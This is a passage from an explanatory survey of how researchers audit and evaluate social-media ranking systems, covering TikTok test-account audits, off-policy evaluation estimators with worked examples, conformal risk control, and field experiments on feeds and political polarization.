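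People can check an AI's judgement of a video's topic and opinion by labelling the video themselves, but they can't check in the same way its guess about what an imaginary 35-year-old would have liked. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the opinion at least 90%. The researchers had found these videos through searches such as "proof earth is flat", so the videos in real feeds may be harder to classify.

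One experiment used 32 TikTok accounts, eight for each of four disputed topics. Each account was first used to watch videos about its topic and then ran on TikTok for 15 days. The accounts assigned to US politics received 5,117 political videos. The others received 735 videos about the flat-earth theory, 126 about vaccination and six about climate change, and cooking videos came to dominate their feeds. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They note that popularity alone can't explain the result, since hashtags about vaccination were about as popular as those about US politics.

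The accounts' own rule probably contributed. An account that rarely sees a matching video about vaccines, but watches every cooking video to the end, keeps giving TikTok evidence of an interest in cooking.

Four further accounts watched equal numbers of left- and right-leaning political videos, and TikTok showed them mostly left-leaning ones. The researchers report that the probability of such a gap arising by chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. With only four accounts, their test could produce a probability that low only if it counted repeated observations of the same account as independent, the mistake that can make a bias appear where none exists. The researchers also say that events in the US at the time may explain the gap.

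### AuditAgent

Scripts often break when an app moves a button. *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system presented at the AAAI conference on AI, is meant to cope with such changes. The auditor demonstrates basic actions such as searching and swiping, and the agent learns each button's position, its appearance and its place in the app's structure. A language model then plays a user with given interests, and the system runs one of three tests:

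- Filter bubble: the agent watches videos on a topic, and the system measures how much the topic's share of recommendations rises.
- Unfairness: the agent watches equal amounts of two topics, and the system measures the gap between their shares of the recommendations.
- Data misuse: the agent turns personalisation off, and the system checks whether the mix of topics stays nearly the same.

The system reports a risk in the first two tests if the number is above a threshold, and in the third if the change is below a threshold. Su and colleagues don't say what the thresholds should be, and they report no audit results.

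The tests also lack control accounts. A user with popular tastes might see a similar mix of topics after turning personalisation off, because a non-personalised feed would contain those topics anyway. To tell this apart from misuse, an auditor would need to know what the platform shows to an account with no history.

The unfairness test has a different problem, which is that it may flag reasonable differences in recommendations. Some of Pecher and colleagues' accounts started with 25 cooking videos and 25 flat-earth videos, and TikTok then recommended many cooking videos but almost none about the flat earth. AuditAgent's test would probably report this as unfair, but few people would want TikTok to recommend flat-earth videos as often as recipes.

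## Can a ranking be judged from logs, without showing it to anyone?

Test accounts can only record a ranking that a platform already uses. A platform can sometimes estimate whether a new ranking rule would do harm before any user sees the results, by using records of what an older rule showed and how people reacted. Researchers call a rule that chooses what to show a "policy", and they call this method off-policy evaluation because the records come from a different policy than the one they want to judge.

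### Reweighting old records

Each time the old rule shows something, the platform has to log what it showed, how likely the rule was to show it, and what happened next. Suppose the old rule chose between two posts at random, showing A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the platform logged complaints. A new rule would show A 30% of the time and B 70%.

| Post | Exposures | Complaints | Old probability | New probability | Weight (new/old) |
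|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

Under the old rule, 6% of exposures led to a complaint. The new rule would show B 3.5 times as often, so each complaint about B counts 3.5 times, and each complaint about A counts 0.375 times. The estimate for the new rule is

(40 × 0.3/0.8 + 20 × 0.7/0.2) / 1,000 = (15 + 70) / 1,000 = 8.5%.

The general formula is the inverse-propensity estimator, where "propensity" means the probability of showing an item:

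V = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>new</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) / p<sub>old</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>).

Here *n* is the number of exposures, *a*<sub>i</sub> the item shown in exposure *i*, *x*<sub>i</sub> the information the system had about the user, and *r*<sub>i</sub> the outcome (1 for a complaint, 0 for none). Dividing by the old probability corrects for how often the old rule chose the item, and multiplying by the new probability weights the outcome by how often the new rule would choose that item.

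The estimate is less precise than a live test of the same size, because 70 of the 85 weighted complaints come from only 20 real ones. Its 95% error bar runs from 5.4% to 11.6%, compared with about 6.8% to 10.2% for a live test that used the new rule 1,000 times.

### When the old rule never showed an item

Now suppose the old rule always showed A, and 1,000 exposures led to 50 complaints. The estimate for the new rule is 50 × 0.3/1 / 1,000 = 1.5%, although the true rate is still 8.5%. The log contains no complaints about B, so the formula treats B as if it never caused any. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate falls short by exactly the amount the missing choices would have contributed. Underestimating complaints makes a harmful rule look safer than it is, whereas underestimating sales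 would make a new rule look worse than it is.

Showing B 1% of the time would help only a little. In 1,000 exposures, the platform would get about ten records of B, each with a weight of 70. With no complaints among the ten, which would happen about a third of the time, the estimate would be 1.5%. With one complaint it would be about 8.5%, and with two it would be 15.5%.

A platform can look for this problem by calculating the effective sample size,

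(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where *w* is the weight of each record. The original 1,000 exposures are worth about 390 by this measure, and the log with 1% of B is worth about 20. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested the measure on decisions such as which customers should get a marketing offer. It was good at telling which logs would give unreliable estimates, but weak at telling which of several new rules a single log could evaluate reliably. Most platforms need the latter.

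Some companies therefore add randomness on purpose. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* that, for a small share of traffic, Netflix picks a title's artwork or preview at random and logs the exact probability of each choice. But real users see these random choices, a drawback that *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) also discusses. A badly chosen film poster does little harm, but a platform that wanted to learn how often a type of post upsets people would have to show it to some of them.

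### Correcting a model's predictions

Another approach, called the direct method, is to train a model on the log to predict the outcome of showing any item to any user, then average its predictions for the items the new rule would choose. This works even for items that the old rule rarely showed, but the estimate is wrong whenever the model's predictions are wrong.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the log to correct them:

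V = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> [m<sub>new</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + w<sub>i</sub> × (r<sub>i</sub> − m(x<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>))].

The term *m*<sub>new</sub> is the model's prediction for what the new rule would show, and *m*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>) is its prediction for what the old rule showed. The difference between *r*<sub>i</sub> and *m*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>) is the model's error on a real exposure. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is the same as before.

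Suppose the model wrongly predicts a complaint rate of 4% for A and 12% for B. Its prediction for the new rule is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 12% = 9.6%. In the log, A received 8 more complaints than the model predicted and B received 4 fewer. The correction is (8 × 0.375 − 4 × 3.5) / 1,000, or −1.1 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 8.5%.

The doubly robust estimate is also correct when the model is right but the probabilities are wrong. If the platform wrongly believed that the old rule had shown A and B equally often, the inverse-propensity estimate would be 5.2%. But a model that correctly predicted 5% and 10% would leave no errors to reweight, so the doubly robust estimate would still be 8.5%. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the estimator is unbiased if either the model or the probabilities are right. If both are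 wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, and if the old rule never showed B, the estimate for B is only the model's prediction.

This protection matters because many platforms have to estimate the old probabilities. When Li replaced exact probabilities with estimated ones, the share of test settings in which the inverse-propensity estimate failed rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust estimate hardly changed. Poorly estimated probabilities could also make the effective sample size misleading, so that the least reliable logs looked best.

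With either estimator, if a platform tries many rules on one log and keeps the best, it will tend to pick a rule that fits chance patterns in that log, and the estimate will be too optimistic. Li fitted rules on one part of the data and judged them on another, which reduced this bias by 58% to 92%. But this method measures how well the fitting procedure works, which isn't quite the same as how well the final rule works.

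### Why whole feeds are harder

A feed is an ordered list, and even ten posts can make 151,200 different ordered lists of six. If the old rule chose evenly among these lists and the new rule would always pick one list for a given user, only about one logged exposure in 151,200 would show that list and be usable, and it would have a weight of 151,200. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) shows that the variance of the estimate can grow in proportion to the number of possible lists.

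To judge a ranking from logs, researchers make assumptions about how people read a list. One method, the pseudoinverse estimator, assumes that each position adds a separate amount to the total outcome. According to *Control Variates for Slate Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), this greatly reduces the variance and introduces no bias if the assumption is true. But the assumption is hard to check and often badly wrong, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024). It is particularly risky for harms that build up, because one video about extreme dieting may do nothing to a viewer who would be harmed by six in a row.

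Many large platforms also use rankers with no randomness, which always put the highest-scoring item first. Tanaka and colleagues give an example in which the old ranker always shows three items in the same order, and the new one uses that order only 10% of the time. The log therefore has no data on the orders the new ranker uses the other 90% of the time.

They use the randomness in what people click. In the example, the user had a 20% chance of clicking the third item under the old ranker and would have a 48% chance under the new one, so whatever followed a click on that item gets a weight of 2.4. This method had a lower error than older estimators in simulations and on data from the video platform Kuaishou. It requires good estimates of the click probabilities and assumes that what people do after clicking doesn't depend on the rest of the list. It also can't measure anything that happens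 without a click, such as distress at a headline someone scrolls past.

### Do the estimates match live experiments?

The usual way to judge a ranking is an A/B test, in which a company shows different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. For *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Netflix estimated from logs how much engagement it would lose by removing particular rows of titles from its homepage, then compared the estimates with the results of 11 tests in which it had removed rows. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.82).

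Other results from Netflix are more mixed. For video previews, Kong and colleagues estimated gains of 0.33% and 0.38% for two new models. In live tests, both models increased streaming by about 0.19%, the second very slightly more than the first. For artwork, two changes had estimated gains of up to 2.2% on some screen formats but no significant effect in live tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the estimates were for single formats and the tests measured the overall effect.

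*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test at Meta, which compared five candidate advert rankers. All five had also served live traffic, so their true click rates were known. Meta's logs didn't contain the old probabilities, because auctions, targeting and other steps change the ranker's choices before an advert appears. The researchers instead trained a classifier to estimate which ranker had produced an exposure. An exposure estimated to be three times as likely to come from the new ranker as from the old one got a weight of 3.

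They also used these weights to train some of the models, so that the models learned most from adverts the candidates would show.

| Method | Average error in click rate | Picked the best of five rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 4.1% | 24% |
| Direct method | 14.1% | 36% |
| Direct method, reweighted training | 11.6% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 1.9% | 38% |
| Doubly robust, reweighted training | 2.0% | 44% |
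| Guessing | – | 20% |

An error of 2% was too large to separate the top candidates, which were nearly tied. In one method's estimates, the best ranker was only 0.15% ahead of the second on average, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 random samples of the data. The direct method had large errors but was still better than inverse propensity for choosing a ranker, probably because its errors were similar for every ranker. Estimates this accurate are good enough to detect a new ranker that doubles complaints, but not to tell which of two good rankers is better.

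More data would reduce some of the error, but not the part from exposures that the old ranker almost never produced. Malmir and colleagues propose estimating the share of such exposures for each candidate and running a live test if the share is too high. With unlimited data, the loss from picking the wrong ranker is at most twice the largest such share. This guarantee is very cautious. In their simulation, the average share was about 12% even when the rankers were most alike, so the guarantee allowed the chosen ranker's click rate to be up to 24 percentage points below the best, though the actual loss was close to zero.

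Researchers still trust live tests most. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) shows that the same reweighting ideas can make these tests more precise when the two rules being compared often make the same choices.

### What the log leaves out

The standard method assumes that one exposure doesn't affect the next. Dudík and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where a treatment changes the patient the doctor sees next time. A feed may change people too. If a month of angry posts makes someone quicker to anger, an analyst who treats each exposure separately will attribute that person's later reactions to the posts they had just seen. The new ranker could have a different effect over a month than the old one, even if every estimate for a single exposure is right. *Beyond Raw Engagement* also warns that evaluating immediate reactions can work against long-term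 results.

The calculation also assumes that users don't affect one another. If a new rule promotes posts that start arguments, people will reply, their followers will see the replies, and some writers will learn to post more provocatively. The old log contains reactions to posts written under the old rule, so reweighting it can't account for changes in what people write. Live experiments can capture slow effects if they run long enough, but they also have trouble with effects that spread between the groups being compared.

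Logs also miss harm that nobody recorded. In the complaints example, B's rate was twice A's, but the two posts would have upset people equally often if upset readers of B were twice as likely to complain. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied a month of data from Kuaishou, where users can flag a video as unwanted. About 71% of users flagged nothing. Among those who flagged any, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. Nearly 9% flagged a video on seeing it again after letting it pass the first time, so a missing flag is weak evidence that a video was welcome.

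### Guarantees about the average feed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a rule will perform. De Toni and colleagues instead use logs to set a limit, with a method called conformal risk control that can be added to an existing recommender without retraining.

1. Give every candidate video a score, such as the predicted probability that this user won't flag it.
2. Remove videos that score below a threshold. A higher threshold removes more.
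3. Take *n* users whose data the model hasn't trained on. For each possible threshold λ, calculate R(λ), the average share of their recommendations that they had flagged.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable rate.

The left side of the formula is what the average rate would be if one more user joined the sample and found every video unwanted. With a target of 1%, the observed rate must be at most 0.9% for 999 users and zero for 99. If new users resemble those in the sample, the expected share of flagged videos is then at most α, however bad the recommender's predictions are, although with worse predictions it has to remove more videos.

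Removing videos leaves gaps, which De Toni and colleagues fill with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. On the Kuaishou data, this kept the rate of flagged videos at or below the target when they reused only videos the user had watched for some time. Without that condition, the method missed the target because people flagged some of the repeats. Meeting the guarantee also lowered the quality of the recommendations, and the system could bring the rate to zero only by removing or replacing every recommendation.

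The limit applies to the average, not to each person's feed. With an average of 1%, ten people out of 1,000 could still get only unwanted videos. The average also covers all the samples the platform might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that lets through more than 1%. A platform would need other statistics to see how unevenly the unwanted videos are spread. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation for Slate Recommendations* (2023) offers one way to estimate that spread for a new rule, using a weighted count of the logged lists whose outcome falls below a chosen level.

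The guarantee covers what users flag, so it also depends on their honesty. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) found that when all users share one threshold, dishonest feedback from some can make recommendations worse for the rest, even though the formal limit still holds. Setting a separate threshold for each user reduced this effect, but this approach requires enough feedback from each person, and most people give very little.

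### A log of clicks evaluates clicks

All these formulas work with any outcome, so the *r* in the inverse-propensity formula can be a click, a complaint, or a user's answer to whether they wanted to see a post. The formulas can correct for the fact that the old rule showed some items more often than others, but they can't turn data on clicks into an estimate of complaints. Clicks and viewing times are the easiest outcomes to estimate precisely, because platforms record so many of them.

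On Kuaishou, flagged and unflagged videos had the same pattern of viewing times. When people flagged a video only the second time they saw it, they had watched it for 10.7 seconds on average. When they didn't flag it either time, they had watched it for 10.5 seconds. A platform that judged its ranker by viewing time would give the ranker about the same credit for showing either kind of video.

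## Do ranking decisions change what people believe?

Researchers use field experiments to test whether ranking changes what people believe, because logs record only what people watched and audits record only what a ranker showed them. Someone who sees more angry posts may come to dislike the other party, or may scroll past and forget them. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds, wait days or months, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the feeds.

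Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. Participants rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. Researchers also ask about party loyalty, factual knowledge and opinions on particular issues, and a feed can affect one of these without affecting the others.

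### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta let outside academics help design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Guess of Princeton University and 16 others worked with Meta's researchers, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). One of the experiments, which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved a random group of consenting users to a reverse-chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left a control group on the usual ranked feed.

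People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization, opinions on issues or political knowledge.

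*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment in the same project. The researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users. They found no effect on any of the eight attitudes they measured, which included affective polarization and belief in false claims.

These experiments are good evidence that using a different feed for a few months during a heated campaign did little to change Americans' political attitudes. They are much weaker evidence about how ranked feeds had affected those attitudes in earlier years, because most participants had presumably been using one throughout that time.

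### The control feed changed during the study

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election. Meta designed these emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, partly by making untrustworthy news less visible. The normal feed shown to the control group therefore changed during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues had not reported.

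Using a separate set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. At that rate, if the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed would have contained 59. If the emergency measures had removed 24% of what the ranked feed would otherwise have contained, it would normally have contained about 78 such posts, and the ordinary ranking would have cut untrustworthy content by 22%, not 41%.

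This is only a rough illustration, because the measures could have affected only about the last 50 of the experiment's 90 days, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used news outlets' ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by any user with two or more reports against them. False stories about the election may also have surged in November, in which case the 24% figure underestimates the measures' effect.

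Guess and colleagues acknowledged that their results might have differed if they had compared Facebook's usual ranking system with a different alternative. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't cover a control feed that changed partway through. *Science*, which published the paper, added an editorial in 2024 warning readers about the problem, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* extends the complaint to the whole collaboration and says that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures.

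The criticism mostly weakens the finding about exposure, because it suggests that Facebook's ranking normally filtered out less of the untrustworthy content than it did during the experiment. The finding about attitudes holds up better, because people in the two groups still saw quite different feeds for three months and gave similar answers. But nobody can say whether a comparison with Facebook's ordinary feed would have produced the same result, or repeat the experiment to find out. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Facebook and Instagram had already changed dramatically by the time the results came out.

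More generally, Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their rankers, so a company that knew it was under study could improve its feed for a few months and then change it back. Researchers do preregister such experiments, publishing their plans in advance so that they can't adjust them to suit the results.

### Switching the ranking on

In the summer of 2023, Germain Gauthier of Bocconi University and three colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's help. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* covers 4,965 active American users, recruited through the polling company YouGov, who stayed in the study for about seven weeks.

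Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people from both groups to one of the two feeds, so some had to switch and others kept the feed they had. This let them measure the effect of turning ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off. The Meta experiments had only tested the effect of turning it off.

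| Answer or behaviour after seven weeks | Kept chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed | Kept ranked feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
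| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and moved the other two attitudes in a conservative direction by 5.5 and 7.4 points. Asking many questions makes false positives more likely, so the researchers also combined all the answers about policy and current events into one index. It rose by 0.12 SD, and a change at least that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

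Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. A lack of data can't explain this, because three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment as in the other. On issue priorities, for example, the results imply an error bar from about −1 to +3 percentage points, which rules out a drop as large as the 4.7-point rise.

Neither switch affected party loyalty or feelings toward the other party (affective polarization), though the ranked feed seems to have changed what some people thought about the news. Most of that effect appeared among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

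### Why switching it off might change nothing

The researchers think the difference comes from whom people follow. A ranked feed includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and X's ranker showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. Some people who switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so the same accounts kept appearing in their chronological feeds.

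To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed with those of people who had not. After seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the switchers' chronological feeds, a rise of nine percentage points. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

This could reconcile the X result with the Meta one. If years of ranked feeds had already influenced which accounts Facebook and Instagram users followed, moving them to a chronological feed would have removed the ranking but kept the accounts it had led them to. The figures in the table also fit this explanation, because on all three attitudes, people who had just switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had been using it all along.

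But the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers never switched the ranking on for a group of chronological users and then off again, which would have directly tested whether the effect lasts. They also had no comparable data from Facebook, where people mostly connect with friends and family and may be slower to add political activists.

Another explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. X gives users the ranked feed by default, so everyone who started with the chronological feed had chosen it. They were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might have made these users respond differently. Random assignment makes each effect trustworthy for its own group, but it can't show why the effects differed.

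Four outside experts praised the experiment's methods in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), but had reservations about how widely its results apply. Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra said that a seven-week experiment can't measure the effect of years of exposure, and warned against assuming that other networks influence people as X does. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that X keeps changing its ranker, and that the results don't show how the ranking would affect a newcomer because the participants were already frequent users.

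Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome argued that the political shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. On this view, X's ranker promoted whatever drew reactions. In the US in 2023 that was conservative content, but elsewhere it might be content with other politics. Efstratiou and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why right-leaning accounts gained visibility on Twitter. This explanation, if correct, does not make the effect on users any smaller.

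### How outsiders can rerank a feed

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one tests only the two options that a platform happens to offer. To test a new ranking rule on real users, researchers have usually needed the platform's cooperation, which they rarely get, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains. A browser extension, a small program that a volunteer adds to a web browser, gets around this because it can change a page before the volunteer sees it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe how theirs works:

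1. When the volunteer opens a feed, the extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends to the browser. It asks for several dozen at once so that there is enough to reorder.
2. It sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server.
3. A program on the server, usually with the help of a language model, scores the posts. It can reorder them, delete some or add others.
4. The extension puts the new list on the page. Adverts and pictures without any text stay where the platform put them.

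Reranking slows the site down, and people might use a slow site less, whatever it shows them. So Stray and colleagues sent the control group's posts through the same server without changing them, and made every group wait equally long. They also introduced the delay gradually over the two weeks before reranking began, so that volunteers wouldn't blame the extension and remove it.

The extension can work only with posts the platform has already selected for the user or that researchers have collected elsewhere, not with the thousands of candidates the platform rejected. It also can't alter a phone app, although people do most of their scrolling on phones.

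### Ten days with fewer hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to test how polarizing political posts on X affect users. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as polarizing, and they made up about a tenth of what people saw.

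The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and ran two experiments. In one, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feeds of the treated group. In the other, it added polarizing posts that agreed with the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group and lasted ten days, with no changes to the feeds for the first three.

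People who saw fewer polarizing posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (error bars from 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more of them ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The true effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimates. But the two experiments found opposite effects for opposite changes, which is less likely to happen by chance than a single result.

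Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were polarizing. The first experiment removed 91% of these, or about 15 a day, while the second increased them by 23%, or about four a day. Adding four polarizing posts a day may have had about as large an effect as removing 15, though the error bars are too wide to be sure.

In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer polarizing posts also reported feeling less angry and less sad, by 5 and 4 points out of 100. Those who saw more reported feeling angrier and sadder by similar amounts. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

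Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. They also asked the final questions one day after the experiment, so the study can't show how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted.

### Five new rankers for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects held over a longer period and on other platforms. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking rules, chose three entries with help from expert judges, and added two rules of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension applied one of the five rules, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans.

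Several of the rules are forms of bridging-based ranking, which promotes content that appeals to people on both sides of a divide. In one of them, Diverse Approval, a language model estimated how valuable and interesting an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and its bridging score was the lower of the two. For example, a post scored 5 for Republicans and 1 for Democrats has the same average as a post scored 3 for both, but their bridging scores are 1 and 3, so only the second post qualifies.

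The table gives each rule's effect on an index of affective polarization, which combined the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends from each party.

| Ranking rule | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
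| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates were negative, and the average across the rules was −0.027 SD. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap between the two party ratings by 1.5 degrees. The differences between the rules were too small to show which was best.

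Stray and colleagues had named ten primary outcomes in advance, and most showed no significant change, including well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.5% for each outcome, but they report only that the p-value for polarization was below 5%. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, also rose slightly, which makes the polarization result somewhat more believable.

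The new rules cut the time people spent each day by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, says that nobody knows why. The title overstates the result, since people spent less time on two of the three platforms, but the losses were small. The gain on X also suggests that a platform's existing ranker doesn't always maximise the time people spend, so a change with social benefits need not cost the company money.

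Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD on an index that asked whether they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of this decline. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but made people's experience worse, so it would do well under a standard based on effects on society and badly under one based on what users want. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization by nearly as much without significantly worsening people's experience, so it is the more promising of the two. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be unpleasant, and that the inserted posts may have displaced ones people valued. They also could not test the rules on users and improve them beforehand.

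### How large are these effects?

Stray and colleagues say that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the 1.5-degree reduction from their rules reversed about two and a half years of growth. But the effect, 0.027 SD, is very small compared with the differences between people. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the treated group would be less polarized than a random person from the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rules had no effect. The X experiment's 0.12 SD shift in political opinions corresponds to about 53.4%.

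Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but the 1.5 is a change in the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties, while the 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. The Challenge's participants also cooled towards their own side, so they must have warmed to the other side by less than 1.5 degrees.

Other methods have larger immediate effects. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found that attempts to reduce partisan hostility, such as arranged conversations or corrections of false beliefs, moved people by an average of 5.4 degrees. But most of these were one-off sessions, and there are doubts about how long the effects last and how many people they could reach. A platform, by contrast, can apply a ranking rule to all its users for years.

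The experiments mostly haven't changed what people know. Chronological feeds didn't affect political knowledge in 2020, and adding credible news to people's feeds for months didn't help the Challenge's participants tell true headlines from false ones. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, similarly found that in two large panels of Americans with records of their online activity, people who used Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more did not become significantly worse at telling true claims from false ones. That study didn't vary anyone's feed, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of using a platform.

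### Who was left in the samples

Both extension studies covered only desktop browsers, which probably made the measured effects smaller. The Challenge accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer. If a participant did half their scrolling on a phone, the extension changed only half of what they saw. Changing all of it might have had up to twice the effect if the effect grows in proportion to exposure, but nobody has tested that. People who read social media on a computer may also respond differently from those who use only a phone.

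The X experiment avoided this problem by using X's own feed setting, but the researchers could rarely see which feed participants were using. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among the smaller number who let an extension check, 89% were on the assigned feed.

Dropout was a bigger problem for the Challenge. Of the 17,095 people who installed its extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers had hoped for up to 12,000. They found no sign that people left some groups more than others. They also compared changes over time, so a group couldn't look less polarized just because its most partisan members had left. The results could still mislead if people who were growing more hostile were especially likely to abandon the altered feeds. They also describe only people willing to tolerate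 a slower browser for five months.

### Effects on what people post

The experiments all compare readers, but ranking may also affect writers. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), David Clementson of the University of Georgia calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". It gives some messages more attention, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Ranking could therefore do serious harm even if no experiment found that a ranked feed persuaded its readers.

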